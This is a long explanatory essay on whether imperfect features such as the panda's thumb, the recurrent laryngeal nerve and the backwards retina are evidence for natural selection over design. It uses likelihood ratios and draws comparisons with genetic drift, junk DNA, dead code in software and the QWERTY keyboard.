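Nelson thinks biologists make claims about God not only to answer creationists on their own terms, because such claims also appear in textbooks and encyclopedia articles, where there is no opponent to answer. He remembers a 1979 lecture at a museum in Pittsburgh where a palaeontologist showed the audience a peccary, a pig-like animal with small toes that do not reach the ground. The speaker asked why God would have created an animal with useless toes, and treated the question as evidence for natural selection.

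### Comparing two probabilities

Gould wrote of "proof", but a flaw can be evidence without proving anything. A more modest version of his argument compares how probable the flaw is on each explanation:

likelihood ratio = P(flaw | selection) / P(flaw | design)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the flaw if selection produced the organ, divided by the probability of finding it if a designer did. The flaw is evidence for selection if the ratio is above 1 and for design if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a severe flaw is not evidence for either.

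The comparison is necessary because we can't reject an explanation just because it makes a feature improbable. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, points out that good hypotheses often make what we observe improbable. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but getting that sequence is no reason to think the coin unfair unless some other hypothesis makes the sequence more probable.

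The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not how probable selection is overall. To get that probability, one has to multiply the ratio by one's odds before seeing the flaw, and people may disagree wildly about those odds. *Critical Notice*, a review of Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution*, gives this disagreement as a reason for working with likelihoods alone, since they don't require a starting probability.

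There are reasons to think that selection could well produce the panda's false thumb from a bear's paw, though they don't yield an exact probability. Ordinary bears already have a slightly enlarged radial sesamoid, the wrist bone that forms the false thumb. According to Dilley, Gould took from Davis the idea that a simple genetic change, perhaps one mutation affecting how fast this bone grew, could have produced the thumb, with the muscles shifting as a mechanical result of the growth. Wang and colleagues add that even a small lump at the wrist would help to stop bamboo slipping out of bent fingers, so selection could have favoured the change from the start.

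The bottom line is much harder to fill in, because "A designer made the panda" implies nothing about the quality of its thumbs without assumptions about what the designer wanted and was able to do. Sober compares this with testing the laws of optics by watching eclipses. An astronomer cannot predict the next eclipse from the laws alone. The astronomer also needs the positions of the sun, moon and Earth, and has evidence for them that does not come from the eclipse.

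Sober says that evidence for such added assumptions must not depend on the theory under test or come from the observation used to test it. Without the second rule, any theory could pass any test. Suppose someone wants to show that the theory that the moon is made of cheese predicts an eclipse at noon. Once they have seen the eclipse, they can add the assumption "either the moon is not made of cheese or there is an eclipse at noon". The eclipse makes this assumption true, and together with the cheese theory it implies the eclipse. But the eclipse does not support the cheese theory, because the person needed to see it to justify the assumption.

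A defender of design breaks this rule by concluding from the panda's thumb that the designer must have wanted a clumsy one. Gould also breaks it by assuming that the designer would have wanted an efficient one. As Dilley acknowledges, Sober applies the same rule to design arguments that start from the excellence of the human eye. *Of Pandas and People*, a well-known intelligent design textbook, concedes that science cannot determine what kind of designer was responsible.

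### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the designer's habits. Suppose that selection would produce a certain flaw with probability 0.6. Of two possible kinds of designer, one reuses old parts and would also produce the flaw with probability 0.6, while the other starts afresh each time and would produce it with probability only 0.01.

The probability of the flaw under design is then an average of 0.6 and 0.01, weighted by how probable it is that a designer would be of each kind. If there is a 0.1 chance that the designer is a reuser, the average is

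0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069

and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.069, or about 8.7. If the chance is 0.9, the average rises to 0.541 and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

| Chance that the designer reuses parts | P(flaw given design) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.541 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1 |

Someone who first thought selection and design equally probable would become about 90 per cent confident in selection with a ratio of 8.7, but only about 53 per cent confident with a ratio of 1.1. The two ratios differ only because they rest on different opinions about designers, and nobody has independent evidence about the designer of living things to settle which opinion is right. Gould's argument is close to the top row, since he assumes that a designer would not reuse parts.

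Collecting more flaws does little to overcome this. Suppose that one designer made everything, that the chance of this designer being a reuser is 0.1, and that flaws occur independently given the kind of designer. A second flaw raises the ratio from 8.7 to nearly 10, and no number of further flaws can take it past 10. The first couple of flaws nearly rule out a designer who starts afresh, but more flaws cannot help distinguish a reuser from selection, because flaws are equally likely under both.

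The ratio can drop below 1, in which case the flaw favours design. For example, if a designer liked odd contraptions and would produce the flaw with probability 0.9, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

### Why shared useless traits are better evidence

Darwin's argument from the useless wings of beetles is better, because it asks only whether species inherited a trait from the same ancestor.

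Teachers use similar reasoning when they suspect copying. If two students both write that the First World War began in 1914, the match is little evidence of copying, because most students who studied will write that. If both write that it began in 1871 with an invasion of Portugal, the teacher will suspect that one copied from the other or that both used the same bad notes, because two students working separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

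The argument about species works in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that a lineage has a certain trait at its start, and suppose that descendants always inherit it faithfully. If two species have a common ancestor, both will have the trait whenever the ancestor had it, so the probability that they share it is *p*. If they had separate and independent origins, the trait has to turn up twice, and the probability is *p* × *p*. The likelihood ratio is

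*p* / *p*² = 1 / *p*

If two species share a useless trait with a probability of 0.01, the match is 100 times as probable under common ancestry as under separate ancestry. For a useful trait with a probability of 0.9, the ratio is only about 1.1. Shared good design is weak evidence of common ancestry because both species would probably have it anyway.

A shared trait is stronger evidence of a common source the less likely it is to have arisen independently. Uselessness suggests that a trait is unlikely to arise twice, because selection would not favor it either time. But useful traits can also be evidence. When students' exam answers match, a mistake that half the class made is poor evidence of copying, while a correct answer in very peculiar wording is good evidence. A useful organ can likewise be evidence of common ancestry if the details of its construction are odd enough.

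The first of the calculation's several assumptions, faithful inheritance, can be relaxed fairly safely. Suppose each species has some independent chance of losing the trait later, and that chance is the same with or without a common ancestor. Both probabilities then shrink by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1 / *p*.

It matters much more that species do not acquire the trait later on their own. Suppose *p* is 0.01 but any lineage without the trait has a 0.1 chance of gaining it afterwards. The ratio then drops from 100 to about 1.7. Shrunken eyes in two kinds of cave fish are therefore weak evidence that they are close relatives, because life in the dark can shrink the eyes of each separately. The remnants of eyes are much better evidence that each kind descends from fish that could see.

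The panda's false thumb shows that a shared feature is not always a sign of close kinship. Red pandas also eat bamboo and have a false thumb, but they are not bears, and Wang and colleagues note that theirs evolved independently. The false thumb is useful, so it could evolve more than once.

The giant panda's thumb is built around the radial sesamoid, a bone that ordinary bears have in the same place. Wang and colleagues show the hand of a much older relative of the bears, from North Dakota, in which this bone is still small. It is long and has no hook in *Ailurarctos*, but is hooked in living pandas. This series is evidence of descent whether or not the thumb works well, and it requires no assumption about what kind of thumb a sensible God would make. Gould's "odd arrangement" is most convincing as a remark about where the part came from.

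Human hands, bats' wings and porpoises' flippers contain the same bones in the same order. To argue from this to common ancestry, biologists need only claim that separate origins would probably not have produced the same arrangement. They often add that an engineer could have designed a better limb for each animal. Nelson traces this added claim to the anatomist Richard Owen, who wrote in 1849 that people do not build boats and balloons on one plan. Owen never tested whether a whale would swim better with other bones. Nelson also cites the zoologist A. J. Cain, who pointed out that even a horse's simple-looking hoof has to adjust to uneven ground and lift without jerking the whole body.

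The assumption most open to dispute is that separate origins would be independent. One designer might have made both species and used the same part twice. Nelson quotes the biologist Søren Løvtrup's remark that "even the Creator may use a good device more than once". If there is a 0.5 chance that the designer copied the first species' version of the trait into the second, and *p* is 0.01, the probability of a match is about 0.005 instead of 0.0001. The ratio in favour of common ancestry drops from 100 to about 2.

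The figure of 100 compares common ancestry with independent origins, so it does not apply to a designer who copies. But Løvtrup's remark was about good devices, and it is less clear why anyone would deliberately copy a useless one. A designer could also copy a part between any two animals, whereas animals inherit only from their own ancestors. Inheritance would therefore produce the pattern Darwin described, in which useless organs turn up among close relatives. A designer who copied only within families would produce it too, but that is an extra assumption, made to fit what naturalists had already found.

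Nelson thinks similar structures can be evidence of descent, but only if they mark out a path by which one form could really have changed into another. He thinks observation has to establish whether they do. The fossil wrist bones are the kind of observation he asks for.

Useless traits that things share are evidence about their history, which may include a designer. A teacher who finds the same strange mistake in two exam papers concludes that the papers have a common source, but it does not follow that nobody wrote them. Likewise, common ancestry counts against the separate creation of each species, but not against the God Shanahan describes, who lets species evolve under natural laws.

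### When the maker is human

Nelson's examples of things that are obviously imperfect but did not evolve are a stapler that keeps jamming and a jug that dribbles. They are easy to judge because everybody knows what staplers and jugs are for, so nobody has to guess what their makers intended.

When a product has human makers, investigators can often find the evidence that is missing in the panda's case. They can ask the engineers what a part was meant to do, read their drawings, compare the product with earlier ones, and remove the part to see what stops working. A historian could read what engineers wrote at the time, for instance, to confirm that the racing car's useless tail came from a false theory about drag.

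Such evidence can replace the guesses in the invented example. Suppose a washing machine has a bracket that holds nothing. If the manufacturer's records show that ninety of its last hundred models reused parts from older ones, that is a good reason to put the chance of reuse at around 0.9. This estimate is based on the other models rather than the bracket, so it satisfies Sober's rule. The bracket is then what one would expect from this manufacturer and gives no reason to doubt that engineers designed the machine, though it may still help identify the older model it came from.

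People can lie about their aims or forget them, and records can be wrong, but other evidence can expose the lie or mistake. Even when nobody is left to ask, knowing that the maker was human helps a great deal. An archaeologist may not know what an oddly shaped flint was for, but she knows what human hands can do and how flint breaks. She can also try to make a copy, and she may find failed attempts nearby.

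## How natural selection produces and keeps imperfect features

Biologists know enough about natural selection to say what kinds of flaw it tends to leave in features such as the panda's thumb. Some of these flaws would also appear in a good engineer's work. Others result from selection's lack of foresight or from chance, and these are better evidence of where a feature came from.

### Building on what already exists

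In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) argues that evolution works much more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, while a tinkerer has no definite plan and makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, such as a radio cabinet out of a broken chair. Lungs are one of his examples. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with little oxygen swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish whose gullets had more surface did better, so pouches in the gullet grew larger over the generations and eventually became lungs.

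Animals that start with different anatomy evolve different solutions to the same problem. Losos (2017), in *Natural Selection*, compares dolphins and penguins, which both descend from land animals and chase fast prey. Dolphins swim with their tails. Penguins swim with their wings because their ancestors had tail feathers but no bony tail that could evolve to propel them.

Tinkering can also fail to reach a better design, because every intermediate form has to compete with the existing one. Suppose an animal's present lung gives it a fitness of 10 and a different kind would give it 12, but anything in between would give only 8. An engineer could switch straight to the better lung, but a population could not get there by small steps, because animals at 8 would leave fewer offspring than animals at 10. Biologists say such a population is on a local peak. *Why sauropods had long necks; and why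 giraffes have short necks* suggests that the mammalian lung is on such a peak and is unlikely ever to become like a bird's lung, which air flows through.

The physicist Carroll (2007), in *Designs, Intelligent and Stupid*, adds that evolution's small steps are changes to genomes, not to bodies. A slightly different body might be better, but there may be no small genetic change that would produce it. This seems to be the problem with the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx (voice box). The nerve runs from the brain down into the chest, loops round a large artery near the heart and comes back up the neck.

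Wedel (2012), in *A monument of inefficiency*, explains the recurrent laryngeal nerve's detour by how embryos grow. The nerve forms behind the embryo's main arteries before there is a neck. As the neck develops, the heart and its arteries move down into the chest and pull the nerve with them. In the tallest giraffes, whose necks are 2.4 metres long, the nerve's path from brain to larynx is nearly 5 metres. Living amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals all have the loop, so Wedel infers that extinct dinosaurs had it too. *Supersaurus* had a neck at least 14 metres long, which would make the path at least 28 metres.

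A shorter route is physically possible, since another nerve, the superior laryngeal, takes one. But the variants that selection would need do not seem to occur. In fewer than 1 per cent of people, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the larynx, but only because an artery has developed abnormally and nothing pulls the nerve down. On the left side this happens in about 0.04 per cent of people, always in those whose internal organs are reversed left to right. It never happens on both sides. Selection has improved the giraffe's nerve without shortening it. The fibres are thicker and better insulated than usual, so they carry signals faster, which makes up for some of the extra length.

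It is unclear how much the recurrent laryngeal nerve's detour through the chest harms a giraffe, and not all of the nerve's length is wasted, because it also serves the windpipe and gullet. The detour is still good evidence about origins, because a designer starting from scratch would have no obvious reason to include it, though one who had to grow every animal from the same kind of embryo might be unable to avoid it.

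### Trade-offs

The giraffe's neck itself is a trade-off. It lets the animal eat young acacia leaves that its competitors cannot reach, and these leaves contain more protein than the food of grazing animals. According to *How long limbs reduce the energetic burden on the heart*, biologists think this food helps giraffes to breed all year round and perhaps to survive droughts. But the neck makes up 7 to 8 per cent of the animal's weight, and this tissue takes energy to grow and maintain. The larger burden is the extra work the heart does to pump blood up to the head. Long legs reduce this work because they raise the heart along with the head.

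A shorter neck would put less strain on a giraffe's heart, but the giraffe would reach fewer leaves. A designer would also have to work against gravity, so a hard-working heart is much weaker evidence of selection than a nerve that takes a needlessly long route.

### Traits that change together

Selection for one trait can change others, because one gene may affect several traits (pleiotropy) or the genes for two traits may lie so close together that offspring usually inherit both. Domestic animals of many species have white patches, floppy ears or curly tails that their wild relatives lack. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that these features were by-products of breeding for tameness. In Siberia in 1959, he began the best-known experiment on such by-products, trying to reproduce them in foxes.

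*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes Belyaev's method of breeding tame foxes. He began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters bred only the tamest foxes, in later years usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, so any lasting change in tameness should have come from their genes. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups belonged to an "elite" that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. After 30 to 35 generations, the elite made up 70 to 80 per cent.

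New physical traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. White patches came first, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and later by shorter legs and misaligned jaws. Most stayed rare, occurring in from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand. Trut reports that some also occurred on commercial fur farms, but at a tenth of the rate or less.

The experiment did not start with wild foxes, as popular accounts often claim. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, trace the animals to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Some of the Canadian foxes were already friendly, and some had floppy ears or white markings, which breeders had deliberately encouraged. Belyaev's selection therefore did not create these traits, though it could have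 made them more common. Lord and colleagues give these frequencies for the experiment:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The ears hardly differ. The differences in white patches and tails are large, but Lord and colleagues point out that both populations were small and had few founders, so a gene could have become common in one of them by chance. Trut had argued against a related explanation, inbreeding, because crosses with outside foxes kept it low and because some of the new traits come from dominant genes, which the founders could not have carried without showing them. But a rare dominant gene can also become common by chance.

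A stronger test would be whether the tamer foxes among those selected are more likely to have white patches. Lord and colleagues found no report of such a link, and in rats bred for tameness, white spotting and tameness had separate genetic causes. There is better evidence linking tameness to earlier breeding. An early study of the foxes found that the less fearful ones bred earlier in the year, and that foxes which grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early. This may simply be because stress makes captive animals breed less.

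Breeding for tameness seems to alter other behaviour. *The domestication of the larynx* reports unselected changes in the behaviour and body chemistry of wild-caught rats, and *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* finds a behavioural change in the wild ancestors of chickens. Researchers mainly dispute whether domestic mammals share a set of traits with one cause. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021), in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*, attribute the set to genetic changes in neural crest cells, embryonic cells that help form pigment, the face and the glands that release stress hormones. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* objects that traits can change together without a gene that affects them all.

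*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the criticism of the fox experiment but considers Lord and colleagues' criteria too strict. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, a reply by Lord, Larson and Karlsson, argues that loosening the criteria would not help, because many studies compare domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic horses.

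The pigment gene *oca2* in a Mexican fish is a clearer case of one gene with two effects. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers damaged this gene. The fish with the damaged gene were albino and slept less than their normal siblings.

### The limit set by chance

Some flaws persist because they do too little harm for selection to remove them. Chance partly determines which animals breed and which of their genes they pass on, so gene frequencies fluctuate from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a thousand.

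The usual measure of drift is the effective population size, *N*ₑ. This is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation by chance as fast as the real one does, and it is often far below the actual number of animals. A variant behaves almost as if it were neutral when its effect on fitness, *s*, is well below

1 / (2*N*ₑ)

Here *s* is the proportional change in fitness from one copy of the variant, in a species with two copies of each gene. With an *N*ₑ of 10,000, the threshold is 1/20,000, or 0.00005. Conventions differ slightly, and *Diversity and metabolic energy in bacteria* puts the threshold at about 1/*N*ₑ. The exact figure matters little because the change from drift to selection is gradual.

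A formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows how gradual it is. Suppose that each copy of a new variant lowers fitness by *s*. Its chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, as a fraction of a neutral variant's chance, is

*x* / (*e*ˣ − 1), where *x* = 4*N*ₑ*s*

With an *N*ₑ of 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Loss of fitness per copy | Chance of spreading, relative to a neutral variant |
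|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 90% |
| 0.00005 | 31% |
| 0.0005 | about 4 in 100 million |

The variant in the top row spreads almost as easily as if it did no harm. If *N*ₑ were a million, *x* would be 20 instead of 0.2, and the same variant would have almost no chance of spreading. Small populations can therefore accumulate slight flaws that selection would keep out of large ones.

The biologist Michael Lynch used this reasoning to explain why organisms do not copy their DNA more accurately. Mutations do more harm than good on average, so selection should favour better copying. But as copying improves, fewer harmful mutations are left to prevent, so each further improvement brings less benefit. Eventually the benefit is so small that drift overwhelms it, a limit Lynch calls the drift barrier. The benefit is especially small in species that reproduce sexually. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic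 and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that a gene variant that causes extra mutations is soon separated from most of them, as parents' chromosomes mix. Selection against the variant therefore reflects only about one generation's worth of damage.

Lynch's hypothesis predicts that species with larger effective population sizes (*N*ₑ) have lower mutation rates. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to *N*ₑ across a thousandfold range. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* presents the hypothesis as a less certain explanation of differences among mammals, whose effective population sizes are more alike.

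*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* presents a more serious difficulty for Lynch's account of mutation rates. It estimates that selection should be able to improve copying in baker's yeast until the functional part of the genome gets only about 0.0000005 mutations per generation, when drift would prevent further improvement. The observed number is 0.0017, more than 3,000 times as high. Estimates of this limit depend on uncertain assumptions, but a gap that large suggests that something besides drift keeps the mutation rate up. This does not affect the basic point that selection cannot correct very slight flaws.

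### What happens when a part is no longer useful

Once a part stops being useful, selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. How quickly it decays depends on how often such mutations arise, how many resources the part takes to maintain, and whether its genes also affect something still in use. Shared genes can preserve a useless part. Male mammals have nipples because embryos of both sexes start to form them, and females need them. Shared genes can also speed up a part's loss if a mutation that damages it improves something else.

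Cave populations of the Mexican cavefish, *Astyanax mexicanus*, may have lost their eyes for several of these reasons. They can interbreed with the species' sighted river populations, so researchers can trace the genes responsible.

One explanation is that mutations simply built up in the dark. The German geneticist Horst Wilkens defended this view for some fifty years. Culver and colleagues discuss a formula for whether there has been enough time. In a small population, the probability that a broken version of a given gene has completely replaced the working one after *t* generations is roughly

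1 − *e*⁻ᵘᵗ

where *u* is the chance per generation that a working copy breaks. Let *u* be 1 in 100,000. If the cave fish separated from the river fish 175,000 generations ago, as one genetic analysis suggests, the probability is about 0.83. Another study suggests that they separated only 20,000 years ago. With five years to a generation, that would make the probability about 0.04. The calculation shows that mutation and drift could have been enough, but not that they were.

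A second explanation is that blindness saves energy. Measurements of fish tissue show that eyes, and the parts of the brain that serve them, use a lot of energy. Most of the saving would come in adult life, because cavefish embryos still start to build eyes, which then degenerate. Whether the fish needed to save energy is less certain. Charles Breder, who studied them in the caves, doubted that they were short of food. Culver and colleagues point out that darkness makes food harder to find even where it is plentiful, and that conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived.

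The third explanation is that selection favoured something else that happened to damage the eyes. A gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos than in river fish. Altering its activity changed the eyes, the jaws and the number of taste buds. Cavefish also swim towards vibrations, which helps them catch prey in the dark. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* argues that selection for this behaviour helped shrink the eyes, because crosses between cave and river fish traced both traits to the same two regions of the genome. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, replies that this does not show that the same genes affect both traits, because each region contains many genes.

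Immigration from the surface makes mutation alone a less likely explanation for blindness in cavefish. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* notes that many blind populations receive immigrants, whose working genes should slow the spread of blindness. In a model that Culver and colleagues describe, mutation can be the main cause only if immigration is rarer than mutation, while selection can be if the advantage of blindness is more than 48 times the immigration rate. If one fish in 10,000 were an immigrant each generation, the advantage would have to exceed about half a per cent, which is plausible.

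Borowsky thinks all three causes probably contributed. Culver and colleagues also expect that both selection and neutral mutation mattered, as do Rétaux and Casane (2013) in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*. Culver and colleagues complain that in most studies, researchers look for only one cause and don't test the others once they find signs of it.

### The dispute over adaptationism

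In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists relied too often on adaptation alone to explain traits. They accused biologists of dividing an animal into separate traits and thinking up a use for each. If a trait seemed less than ideal, biologists called it a compromise between several uses, so even flaws became evidence of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin also objected that biologists accepted such stories merely because they were plausible, and confused a trait's present use with the reason it arose. A male tyrannosaur might have used its tiny front legs to stimulate a mate, but that would not explain how the legs became tiny. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to also consider genetic drift, links between traits and the limits of inherited body plans.

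*Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* notes that almost every mammal has seven neck bones, from giraffes to whales with hardly any neck. The length of a giraffe's neck bones is probably an adaptation to feeding or fighting, but their number is not. A biologist who looked only at giraffes might invent a reason why seven is the best number for eating from trees.

Defenders of adaptationism replied that it is still the best way to start. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that asking what a part is for had led to many discoveries. He also argued that nobody can prove directly that a trait is due to chance, so biologists should first try to rule out explanations by selection. John Maynard Smith and Geoff Parker defended mathematical models that assume an animal does as well as possible within stated limits. In their view, a failed prediction shows that the assumed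 limits or benefits were wrong, because the models do not test whether animals are perfect.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared studying an organism to taking apart an unfamiliar machine. An engineer who did not expect most parts to have a purpose would learn little. Dennett thought careless stories about adaptation called for better tests, not a different method. Gould and Lewontin's title refers to the curved triangles under the domes of St Mark's in Venice, which they treated as an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches. Dennett replied that builders knew other ways to fill the space and probably chose this one because it made a good surface for mosaics.

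Dennett and Mayr argue persuasively for starting with a feature's possible uses, but researchers also need a way to conclude that it has none. Eye loss in cavefish shows the danger of stopping at the first plausible answer, since saving energy, finding food and mere decay each sound convincing.

### The backwards retina

People can also be too quick to judge an organ badly made. Jacob notes that an octopus's eye works almost exactly like ours, except that its light-detecting cells point towards the light and ours point away from it. In a human eye, light passes through layers of nerve cells before reaching the detecting cells. The nerve fibres lie in front of the detecting cells and leave the eye through a gap, which creates a blind spot. *Paleomimetics* lists this blind spot among nature's imperfections and points out that octopuses and squid do not have one.

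Later research has made the retina's backwards arrangement look more sensible. In 2007, Kristian Franze and colleagues showed that long cells in the retina, called Müller cells, guide light through the nerve layers much as optical fibres do. These layers are thinnest at the centre of the human retina, where sight is sharpest. The arrangement also puts the light-detecting cells against a layer of tissue that recycles their light-sensitive chemicals and clears away worn-out material, with a rich blood supply just behind it.

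Any critics who thought that the nerve layers simply spoil the image were therefore wrong. The blind spot is still a flaw, though it is usually harmless because each eye sees what the other misses. The benefits also do not explain why the retina faces backwards, since Gould and Lewontin's distinction between present use and origin applies here too. The Müller cells may have come to guide light because the nerve layers were already in the way.

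### Junk DNA

Biologists can also be too quick to conclude that something has a function. In 2012, a large research project called ENCODE reported that about 80 per cent of the human genome had some biochemical function, and many newspapers announced the end of "junk DNA". ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or certain proteins attached to it.

Dan Graur and colleagues objected in 2013 that ENCODE had used "function" too loosely. Cells copy some DNA by accident, and proteins attach to many places on it where they do nothing useful. DNA has a function in the strict sense only if selection has kept it for what it does, so mutations that disrupt it should disappear more often than mutations elsewhere. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues compared the genomes of several mammals and estimated that selection preserves only about 8 per cent of the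 human genome.

The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because some DNA may matter for its length and not its exact sequence, and comparisons between species can miss functions that evolved recently. But it would take a great deal of such DNA to raise the figure to 80 per cent. An onion's genome is also about five times the size of a human's, which is hard to explain if most DNA is necessary.

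Genetic drift can explain how useless DNA builds up. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* suggests that selection removes useless insertions from bacteria, which have enormous populations. Large animals have smaller effective populations, so an insertion may reduce fitness too little for selection to remove it.

The biologist Sean Eddy proposed in 2013 that researchers put long stretches of random DNA into cells and measure how much of it the cells copy and how many proteins attach to it. Random DNA has no history of selection, so the results would show how much activity to expect from DNA that has no function.

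## Why deliberately designed things also keep useless parts

Engineered products also contain parts that do nothing. The cheapest version of a car often has blank plastic panels on its dashboard where more expensive versions have buttons for heated seats or fog lights. The manufacturer knows the panels are useless to the owner but fits them because making one dashboard for every version costs less than making several. Male mammals have nipples for a similar reason, since both sexes develop from the same early body plan, though nobody designed that plan.

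Software is a good place to find out how common such leftovers are, because researchers can check every part of a program.

### Unused code

Programmers use the term "dead code" for code that never runs. In *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, Romano, Vendome and colleagues counted it in Java programs. They found 2,484 candidate programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and managed to build working versions of 35. Java programs consist of methods, named blocks of code that can call one another. A software tool followed the calls from each program's starting point and marked every method it could not reach as dead.

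Of the 35 programs, 32 had dead methods. On average, 15.94 per cent of a program's methods were dead, and the median was 11.95 per cent. The sample is small and covers only desktop programs in one language, and programmers may have meant some of these methods for future use. But Romano and colleagues also collect earlier results from commercial software, where the shares were larger:

| System | What researchers counted | Share |
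|---|---|---|
| Industrial system written in .NET | Methods that never ran while researchers monitored it | 25% |
| Part of an industrial web system | Unused files that the developers then removed | about 30% |
| Another industrial system | Code that no current developer understood, which turned out to be dead | 30–50% |

As with junk DNA, the share of code that is useless depends on how you define use. A method that runs once every few years would seem unused to anyone who monitored the system for a few months.

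The drawing program LaTeXDraw contains two methods for resizing a dot when the user resizes a group of shapes that includes it. These methods never run, because the program does not let users put dots in groups. They are also faulty, because they move the dot instead of resizing it. Methods with the same names resize other shapes, such as rhombuses, and users would soon notice a fault in those. Nobody notices a fault in code that never runs, just as selection does not remove mutations that damage a cavefish's useless eyes.

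### Why programmers leave it there

Romano and colleagues interviewed six software professionals, who agreed that dead code makes a program harder to understand and change but still had reasons for keeping it. One had just written code that would go unused until the next year's television sets. Another often kept old code for a while after replacing it. Programmers also create dead code by accident, when they change a method without realising that it was the only one calling another.

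When the interviewees were short of time, they labelled code they suspected was dead and left it in place. They were most cautious with programs their company had taken over from another company. If deleting something caused a fault, the customer could ask why anyone had touched code that worked. The interviewees also tolerated methods that ran only during testing, which are useful to testers but not to customers.

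The researchers interviewed only six people, all from their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each reason is. But the interviewees' behaviour fits a theory that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. He argued that people seldom have the knowledge or time to find the best option. Instead they "satisfice", which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets this standard, lowering it if they find none. A programmer who satisfices stops when the program works well enough, even if it contains unnecessary parts.

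Some made-up numbers show why leaving a useless part alone can even be the best choice. Suppose that a dead method wastes two hours of a team's time each year because people stop to puzzle over it. Deleting it would take an hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that something depends on it after all and that the repair would take 500 hours. The average cost of deletion is then

1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6 hours

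The time spent deleting the method would take three years to recover, so a team that plans to replace the program in two years should leave the method alone. If the chance of a hidden dependency were only 0.1 per cent, deletion would take an average of 1.5 hours, and the team would recover that time within a year. Programmers rarely know which probability is closer to the truth, especially in code that somebody else wrote.

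Dead code can create unnecessary work and make programs harder to understand. In the industrial .NET system, changes to dead methods made up 7.6 per cent of all changes. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) reports that 48 per cent of those changes were unnecessary, for example because developers later deleted the method. Romano and colleagues found in experiments with students that dead code made an unfamiliar program harder to understand. In one experiment with 47 students, however, it made no clear difference to how well they could change a program they had already studied.

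Someone may leave a dead method in a program because they think removing it is too much trouble or too risky, whereas slight flaws in organisms can persist when chance outweighs selection.

### Keeping a flaw for compatibility

Designers sometimes keep a known mistake because other things depend on it. Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, although it was not one. Microsoft copied this mistake from an older rival, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two programs' dates would match. Both stored dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so correcting the mistake now would shift almost every date in existing spreadsheets by a day.

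A design can also persist because people have learned to use it. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The American inventor Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners developed it around 1870 and, according to the usual account, arranged the letters to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. The keyboard seems to preserve traces of an earlier alphabetical layout. Its middle row includes D, F, G, H, J, K and L, which is the alphabet from D to L without E and I. American Heritage points out that the common letter A is under one of the weakest fingers, and that Sholes did not foresee touch-typing.

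The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY survived because typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists knew how to use. Changing the keys on a machine was fairly cheap, but retraining typists was expensive. David thought this left everyone with an inferior keyboard. In the 1930s, the education professor August Dvorak had developed a rival layout that put the most common letters on the middle row. David cited US Navy experiments which suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

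Gould drew on David's account in his essay "The Panda's Thumb of Technology". He treated QWERTY as a product of history, like the panda's thumb, that survived because it was there first. According to *Natural Reflections on an Imperfect World*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times review of the book containing the essay, he used the keyboard to illustrate "the principle of imperfection". Gould did not think imperfection was always a drawback. The engineer John Lienhard quotes his remark that "streamlined optimality contains no seeds for change".

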